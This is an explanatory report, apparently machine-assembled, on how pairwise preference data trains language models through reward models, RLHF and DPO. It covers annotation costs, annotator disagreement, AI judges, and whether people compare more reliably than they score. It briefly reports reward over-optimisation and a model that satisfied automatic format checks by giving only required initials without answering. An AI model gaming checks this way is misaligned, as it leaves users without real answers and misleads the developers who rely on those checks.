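# The limits of pairwise preference data for fine-tuning language models

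## What is pairwise preference data, and how is it used to train a model?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That makes it good at continuing a passage, but not reliably good at answering a question, so developers train it further on smaller, selected sets of data, a step called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually begins with example answers for the model to imitate. Many developers then add pairwise preferences. Each one records which of two answers to the same prompt a person, or another AI model, preferred. Part of the appeal is that, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

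### One record

Suppose a model answers the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" twice. The model picks each word partly at random, so the two answers usually differ. Answer A is "About six minutes, then put it in cold water." Answer B is "Boil it until it is done to your taste." An annotator, a paid judge who works from written guidelines, reads both and picks A.

The developer stores each comparison as a triple of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the answer that won and $l$ for the one that lost. A training set is a long list of these triples. Ideally, both answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and comparisons of another model's answers are a less reliable guide.

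### From choices to rewards

To learn from choices, a developer needs a theory of how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward, a number for how good it is, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of each choice:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

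The left side is the probability that the annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$. The reward of an answer $y$ to that prompt is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the probability that the annotator picks A is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or 73%. Equal rewards would make it 50%, and a gap of 3 would make it 95%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give 73% again, since only the gap matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how likely one is to beat the other, whatever their level of play.

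Researchers who use this model know that it is a simplification. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists ways in which real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single hidden reward: they change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

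Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. This is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta r)\big], \qquad \Delta r = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

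$\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $r_\phi$ for its estimate of the reward, $\Delta r$ for the gap between the two answers' estimates, $D$ for the dataset of triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them. The logarithm is natural. For the egg pair, with estimates of 2 and 1, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$, and training would have pushed harder to raise B's estimated reward relative to A's.

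Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the loss, so the data cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Developers set it by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes models trained to summarise Reddit posts, shifts the rewards so that the human-written reference summaries average zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, does the same with answers written by annotators.

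### Training the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotator. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to judge anything at this stage. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

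The language model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term is the average reward of its answers to prompts from the dataset. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, if answer A has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$, which reduces its reward from 2 to 1.77.

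The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained models under different penalties and had annotators compare their summaries with the reference ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more they got worse while the predicted reward stayed high, until the reward model tended to score summaries higher when people liked them less. The penalty also keeps the model from settling on one high-scoring answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked annotators to judge only the style of a text, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

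Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model and scale each answer's probability up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add to one, and there are far too many answers to compute it cheaply. But the equation can run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

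$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the language model directly on the triples. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the number of times more probable answer $y$ is under the model in training than under the reference model. The loss is then

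$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with an implied reward in place of an estimated one. The implied reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began. At the start, the logarithms for both answers are zero, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$. For the egg pair to reach the 73% of the earlier example, and a loss of 0.31, its two implied rewards must differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A against B must then rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Modest changes at each word can produce a factor this large, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

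Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the implied reward still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run.

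### Other labels for the same answers

An annotator who has read answers A and B could record much more than a choice between them, or something other than a choice. A ranking could include a third answer, C ("Twelve minutes"), which would give a hard yolk.

| Form of feedback | What the annotator might record | Compares answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | A over B | Yes |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C | Yes |
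| Preference strength | A is much better than B | Yes |
| Rating | A: 4 out of 5; B: 2 out of 5 | No |
| Binary label | A: good; B: bad | No |

Pairwise preferences and rankings are ordinal feedback, which means they give only the order of the answers. Ratings are meant to be cardinal, so they also show how large the differences are, provided that the annotator treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Statements of preference strength, such as "much better", fall in between because they show roughly how large the gap between two answers is but don't rate either answer on its own.

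Developers often collect richer forms of feedback and then reduce them to pairs. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which speeds up collection because each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept each prompt's pairs together as one training item. The annotators also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for faults such as made-up facts or harmful advice, but the reward model's loss doesn't use either.

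The strength of a preference is usually discarded too. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie in Anthropic's early work. The Anthropic researchers still reduced the answers to a binary signal for the reward model. Ratings can also be turned into pairs. The UltraFeedback dataset and its descendants match the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Ties don't fit easily into a triple with one winner and one loser. Christiano and colleagues kept them by splitting the label evenly between the two options, and dropped the pairs that people said they could not compare.

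The reward-model loss and the DPO loss both subtract one answer's score from another's, so neither can be used on a single answer with a rating or a thumbs-up. Training on such labels requires a different loss, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces one for binary labels.

### Why early researchers chose comparisons

To train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and say which showed the better behaviour. They asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

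The researchers also tested whether comparisons train a reward model better than numerical scores do. In place of a person, they used a program with access to the true reward, and fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to its exact scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. Because the program made no human errors, the robot result favours comparisons as a training target but doesn't show whether people are better at comparing than at scoring.

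Ziegler and colleagues, who applied the method to language models, give the same reason in a footnote. In early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. They had annotators pick the best of four continuations, to spread the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. For each style task, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 such choices, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. A year later the summarisation project also used comparisons, citing recent work in a one-line footnote. The choice therefore rested on researchers' experience with their own annotators, and measurements of how accurately people compare and score came mostly from elsewhere.

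### Where pairwise data stands in 2026

Preference training is still a standard stage of model development. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative to RLHF for models with public weights. However, the sources of the preference judgments have changed, as have the tasks that depend on them.

The judge is now often an AI model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) lists "rankings of possible responses" among the training data that Claude constructs using a written statement of the values Anthropic wants it to have. According to Lambert, the split between human and AI judging for the newest models is not public. AI feedback changes the source of the label but can keep the same form, and the mathematics above is then the same whether a person or an AI model picked answer A.

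For tasks with checkable answers, developers increasingly train without preference data and reward the model when a program confirms that its result is correct. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) credit this method with the greatest advances in reasoning, agentic behaviour and tool use, and they credit preference data with the success of instruction and safety training. Developers can also use these checks to create preference pairs, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with a wrong one.

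Automatic checks also have problems. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a team that built a language model for a company's internal requests and wanted it to follow precise formatting instructions. DPO did not improve compliance and made answers about one and a half times as long. The team switched to reinforcement learning with programs that checked each constraint, and measured compliance rose quickly. But the answers then became shorter, and in one case the model gave only the initials that the prompt required, without answering the user's question. This is one team's experience on one kind of task, which programs could check. For most writing and advice, no program can decide which answer is better, so developers still depend on someone's judgment.

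Critics make three complaints about collecting that judgment as a pair. First, preferences are relatively scarce and expensive to collect, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues. Second, a comparison shows which answer is better, but not by how much, or whether either is good. Zhao and colleagues argue that this missing information can keep a model far below its best even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Third, products mostly gather feedback on single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than comparisons between two.

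## What does a usable comparison cost?

An annotator can choose between A and B in a moment. Most of the cost of a comparison comes earlier, from reading and checking, or later, when other annotators disagree and the developer has to decide whether to keep the pair.

### A price from 2023

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that it costs $0.67 to have a human choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and $0.06 to have an AI model do it.

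The human figure is based on the prices of Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about $0.11 for every 50 words an annotator had to read. A post with its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one comparison cost $304/50 \times 0.11 = 0.67$ dollars. The AI figure uses GPT-4's prices at the time, with 830 tokens (word fragments) of input at $0.03 per thousand and 61 tokens of written reasoning at $0.06 per thousand. The researchers doubled the result because AI judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, so the model has to judge each pair in both orders.

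This is the price of one person reading one short pair once. Lee and colleagues note that they left out the training of annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge. A fuller account of the cost $C$ of one usable pair might look like this:

$$C = \frac{2g + n\,t\,w}{1-d} + \frac{F}{N}$$

Here $g$ is the cost of generating one answer, $n$ is the number of people who judge each pair, $t$ is the hours each person spends per pair, and $w$ is their hourly pay. The developer throws away a share $d$ of the pairs. $F$ is the fixed cost of finding and training annotators, spread over the $N$ pairs that remain. The \$0.67 estimate sets $n$ to 1 and $g$, $d$, and $F$ to zero.

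Leaving out $g$ changes the estimate little. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* that running their language model cost a negligible amount compared with the annotators. Each of the other terms can multiply the price.

### Time, checking and pay

How long a comparison takes depends mostly on what the annotator has to read. CH-Wang and colleagues gave annotators a source document, a deliberately hard question about it and two long answers. A plain choice between the answers took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes.

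Comparing professional work takes far longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark built from real tasks in 44 occupations, such as producing legal documents and spreadsheets. Experts read a request and up to 17 reference files, then ranked the finished work without being told who or what had made it. Each comparison took over an hour. The comparisons were for testing models rather than training them, but the judging is the same. With 220 tasks, three samples per task and three graders per sample, evaluating one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

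Annotators spend part of their time checking answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large preference dataset built at the Chinese company Skywork, tested how much this checking helps. The team started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then had the same annotators clean up further training pairs under three conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, it rose by 1.1. Under the full protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and an AI model to run any code, it rose by 3.2. This is one team's experiment on the first round of its pipeline, but the difference is large and suggests that the cheapest human labels may be poor value.

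Pay varies even more than time. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide on a recruiting company's blog, gives a range from $15 an hour for entry-level annotators to more than $500 for specialists. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by PYMNTS in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Finding such people is also expensive. For GDPval, OpenAI required candidates to have at least four years' experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

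Together, these times and rates give a rough range of costs. The last column reflects that a developer may pay for about 4.4 judgments for every pair it keeps, a result explained below.

| Comparison | Time | Hourly pay | One judgment | One usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long answers, entry-level annotator | 7 minutes | $15 | $1.75 | $7.70 |
| Two long answers, software engineer | 7 minutes | $120 | $14 | $62 |
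| Two long answers, attorney | 7 minutes | $400 | $47 | $205 |
| Two pieces of professional work, attorney | 1 hour | $400 | $400 | $1,765 |

No developer has published such a bill, and real projects would mix these rates. Still, the cost in the bottom row is over two thousand times the $0.67 that the 2023 estimate uses for a human label.

Total spending is harder to interpret because much of it buys something other than comparisons. Lu relays an estimate from *Time* magazine that each major AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data made by people. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells such data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), follows a Mercor contractor whose first project was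 to write questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal, at several hours per task. In her second, she graded single conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Neither job, as the feature describes it, involved choosing between two answers.

### Why one judgment is not enough

Annotators disagree often enough that developers pay several of them to judge the same pair. In the project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, two annotators agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) recounts that taking the majority of three raised this to 77%, a gain of five percentage points for three times the money. Agreement among the project's own researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest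 pairs to 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% when they discussed the pairs, but discussion adds further cost.

More votes help if disagreement is mostly error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it is, using the individual labels behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better answer was significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the paper infers a preference from the difference between the scores. It counts a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference.

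By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. The researchers also report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement and gives large disagreements more weight. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both well short of consensus.

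They then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why. A pair could have several causes, so the shares below overlap.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

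One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. In MultiPref, though not in HelpSteer2, annotators also often disagreed about how a model should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that style, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

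This weakens the case for buying more labels. If 60% of readers prefer the short answer, a hundred votes will give a good estimate of that share, but a majority vote will still record the pair as if everyone had agreed. The researchers trained reward models on these datasets and found that the models favoured one answer almost as strongly on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every individual label instead of the majority did not fix this.

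Many developers therefore drop the pairs without a clear winner. Suppose a developer buys three judgments per pair and drops 32% of the pairs, about the share missing from Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. Each usable pair then requires $3/0.68 = 4.4$ judgments. At $0.67 per judgment, it costs $2.96.

Dropping pairs that people disagree on can also make the reward model worse. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. One set held the pairs with the most agreement, one those with the least, one a spread of agreement levels, and one a random sample. The spread gave the best model and the low-agreement set gave the worst. This is probably because people agree most easily when one answer is obviously bad, and a model learns little from such pairs. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs may therefore be paying for the least informative comparisons.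 The experiment covers one dataset of short summaries, so it doesn't show how many contested pairs to keep.

### More answers for each prompt

Another way to lower the price is to get more pairs from each prompt. If a model writes $K$ answers, each can meet $K-1$ others. Counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. The amount of reading depends on how the annotators work. If they judge the 36 pairs one at a time, they read 72 answers, because each of the nine comes up eight times. If one annotator ranks all nine in a single sitting, as InstructGPT's annotators did, that person reads nine answers. In general, ranking $K$ answers together divides the reading by $K-1$.

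Ranking also reduces the number of decisions. An annotator who places each new answer by repeatedly comparing it with the middle of the remaining range needs at most 21 comparisons to rank nine answers. The other 15 of the 36 pairs can be inferred, provided the annotator's preferences are not circular. The 36 pairs contain less information than 36 independent judgments would, since they all come from one person's view of nine texts.

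*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives prices for this set-up at the Chinese company Tencent. Having three annotators judge a pair cost 6.3 yuan, a little under a dollar. The paper puts human annotation for a prompt with nine answers at about 150 yuan. Nine answers make 36 pairs, which would cost 227 yuan at 6.3 yuan each, and the paper does not explain the difference. At either price, annotating the 18,500 prompts used in the study would cost millions of yuan.

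Developers can also leave some pairs out. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes a dataset of expert judgments of paintings, with 50 paintings and so 1,225 possible pairs in each category. The researchers first had an AI model judge all the pairs, and found that a random 612 gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a correlation of 0.986. They then asked the experts to judge only 612. The growth in pairs is therefore a serious expense mainly for developers who want every pair judged.

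### Have AI judges made comparisons cheap?

The usual reply to these costs is that language models can now do the labeling instead of paid people. Li and colleagues paid 0.32 yuan to have gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, label all the pairs for a prompt with nine answers, which is less than 1/400 of the human price.

They also had people review 500 randomly chosen pairs for each main type of prompt, then counted how often the AI label was right, leaving out ties. Random guessing would score 50%.

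| Type of prompt | AI judge alone | AI judge with the correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | not used |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Other, such as reasoning and summaries | 57% | not used |

On problems with a right answer, the judge did barely better than chance because it tended to reward detail and attractive style over correctness. This affected the trained model too. People more often preferred its answers to the old model's, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 of the 240 test prompts. Giving the judge the correct answers, along with changing the data on harmful requests, turned the fall into a gain of 2.08 points and raised the labelling price to only 0.35 yuan. That price excludes the cost of writing the correct answers if the dataset lacks them.

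Cheap AI labels did better on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, although they tested only pairs on which the human annotators had been confident. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% for summaries, and 68% against 76% for helpful conversation). But the AI labels were evidently good enough, because when the researchers trained language models against these reward models, people liked the results equally. For harmlessness, 88% of the AI-labelled version's answers were judged harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled version.

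The judges in both studies are old models, and a 2026 model would make few of gpt-3.5-turbo's mistakes in arithmetic. The newer evidence concerns harder material. For GDPval, OpenAI trained a grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The two rates are close, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. A year later, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an AI judge instead of experts to score AI systems on GDPval tasks. Three small models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of the comparisons. This shows that the verdicts are fairly stable, but not that they are right, because models can share a bias.

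Liu and colleagues most directly tested AI labels as training data. When AI judges alone filtered a batch of preference pairs, the resulting reward model improved by 0.1 points, which could be noise. When people did the filtering, it improved by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points over using the judges unaided. The team then used the human-checked pairs to guide AI judges and reward models in assessing tens of millions more, and ended with 26 million usable pairs. That second stage used no new human labels and produced the largest gains. Using AI this way lowered the cost per comparison by spreading the expense of a small, carefully made human set over a much larger one.

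AI labels are not always close to free, either, and their cost depends heavily on the model. Two studies priced simpler labels on single texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a human label for hate speech on TikTok cost $0.083 and one from GPT-5.2 about $0.001. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers cost a total of £0.41 (about $0.55) per example. A model on the researchers' own hardware would have cost at most $0.0025 per example, and GPT-5.2 Pro about $0.36. On material hard enough to need the strongest AI judges, the saving over crowdworkers may be modest, though the saving over an attorney would still be very large.

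The reply holds for everyday writing and conversation, where a developer can now get a usable comparison for cents or less. It is weaker where a judge has to know whether a contract clause is enforceable or a diagnosis is right. The rates that PYMNTS reports suggest that laboratories have moved their spending towards this kind of work. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. A developer who uses an AI judge also needs some human labels to check whether the judge can be trusted.

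### How much of the cost comes from pairing?

Most of the expense and difficulty described above would remain if annotators judged one answer at a time. An attorney who rates a single contract still has to read the client's request and the supporting files, and still charges $400 an hour. Checking each claim takes just as long. HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed even though they scored answers separately, with a quarter of the pairs diverging.

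Comparing a pair requires reading a second answer, and how much reading that adds varies. It adds little in Lee and colleagues' example, where the summaries their models wrote averaged 132 to 164 characters, so the second summary accounts for about 30 of the 304 words that an annotator reads for each pair. On the same price list, judging one summary would cost about $0.60 instead of $0.67. When the answers are long and the prompt is short, the second answer could nearly double the reading. But people are often quicker to compare than to score, as Nihar Shah and colleagues found in timing experiments on a range of simple tasks.

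CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators choose between two answers and mark the passages they liked and disliked in both. This took only 36 seconds longer than choosing alone, because the annotators had already read both answers carefully. The researchers then had a model rewrite each disliked passage, which turned one comparison into about ten training pairs. They wonder whether the annotators needed the second answer at all, or whether it served mainly to make them read closely.

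The extra cost of pairing is easier to count for AI judges. Scoring nine answers separately takes nine calls to the model, while comparing all 36 pairs in both orders takes 72, though each call yields a finer distinction. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated method for making preference data, uses comparisons despite their higher cost because AI judges often gave similar answers identical scores. To limit costs, the researchers used GPT-4 for only part of the labelling.

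If a developer pays people to read answers, switching from pairs to single answers would therefore save some of the cost, but seldom most of it. The developer would save more by asking people who have already read the answer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest asking the user who requested it, who has usually seen only one answer.

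## Do people compare answers more reliably than they score them?

On simple tasks, people make fewer mistakes when they compare items than when they score them. There is less evidence on model answers, partly because there is often no correct verdict to check people's judgments against. The strongest evidence for comparisons therefore comes from crowdsourcing experiments that didn't involve language models.

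### Seven simple tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment to one of two versions. In an experiment on judging age, one group estimated the age of each person in ten photographs. The other group saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person.

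To compare the two groups, the researchers turned the scores into choices. A participant who put one person at 34 and the next at 41 counted as having picked the second, and two equal scores counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers, but the tagline and search-result tasks did not, so "error" in those two rows means how often participants' choices conflicted with one another.

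| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
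| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring in every experiment, which conflicts with a natural argument for collecting scores. A list of scores contains an order and also shows how far apart the items are, so a researcher who wants only the order should lose nothing by collecting scores and sorting them. The data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add information, gives this argument a formal basis.

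Shah and colleagues say the argument fails because comparing two items is a different and often easier process than scoring both and checking which score is higher. Comparing also avoids calibration problems. One annotator may score more generously than another, or grow harsher over an afternoon. These differences change the scores but usually don't change how an annotator ranks two items seen together.

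Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, checked this explanation on six of the seven tasks. They pooled 2,017 direct choices with 1,671 choices derived from scores and repeatedly reshuffled them into two groups. The reshuffled groups differed as much as the real ones 0.3% of the time. People's direct choices therefore follow a different pattern from the choices their scores imply, although this test cannot show which are better.

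Those counts work out at about six choices per participant in each task, and the six tasks averaged about 12 items each, so each item apparently appeared in only one pair. The people who compared therefore gave half as many answers as the people who scored, which matters when reading the times in the table. Per answer, comparing was much faster for spelling (36 seconds, against 66 for scoring) and distances (10.5 against 19), about as fast for ages and piano notes, and slower for taglines (50 against 34). Because each comparison covers two taglines, a developer who switched from scoring taglines to comparing them would get through more taglines per hour but collect fewer labels.

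### When is a choice worth more than a number?

A lower error rate doesn't by itself make choices more useful than scores, because each choice carries so little information. A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice can take only two. Shah and colleagues worked out how much less noisy than a score a choice must be to make up for this.

Suppose each of $d$ items has a hidden quality, $w_j$ for item $j$. An annotator's score for item $j$ is its quality plus random noise, $w_j + \epsilon_c$. In a comparison, the annotator picks $j$ over $k$ when $w_j - w_k + \epsilon_o$ is positive. Both noise terms are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ for scores and $\sigma_o$ for comparisons. This model of comparisons is called the Thurstone model. It is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

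The researchers then spread $n$ labels evenly over the items or pairs and asked how accurately the best possible method could recover the qualities in the worst case. With enough labels, the average squared error per item is

$$E_{\text{scores}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{choices}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

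where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,\big(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ is a limit on how far any item's quality lies from the average. With ten items, 100 scores and $\sigma_c = 1$, the error for scores is 0.1, just what one would expect from averaging ten scores per item.

Both errors grow with the number of items and shrink with the number of labels in the same proportion, so the choice between formats depends on the noise and on how widely the items differ, not on the size of the project. Wide differences hurt comparisons because they make $\kappa$ small. If one item is far better than another, everyone picks it, and the choices show which item is better but little about how much better it is.

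The constants in the bounds leave a wide range of noise levels for which the theorem doesn't determine which kind of label is better. Since $\kappa$ is never more than ¼, the upper bound for comparisons is at least $80\,d\,\sigma_o^2/n$. The theorem therefore guarantees that comparisons do better only when their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. In practice, comparisons can do better with a much smaller advantage in noise. The researchers recommend collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing between them.

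*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. It also shows that items can be placed on one scale only if the comparisons link them all, directly or through other items. Preference datasets for language models seldom meet this condition, because annotators typically compare a prompt's two answers only with each other. Any link between prompts has to come from the reward model generalising. The theorem shows how a one-bit label can be more useful than a numerical score, but it does not quantify the trade-off for reward models.

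### When scores and choices disagree about model answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tried both formats on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or marked them as equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and converted the scores into pairwise choices.

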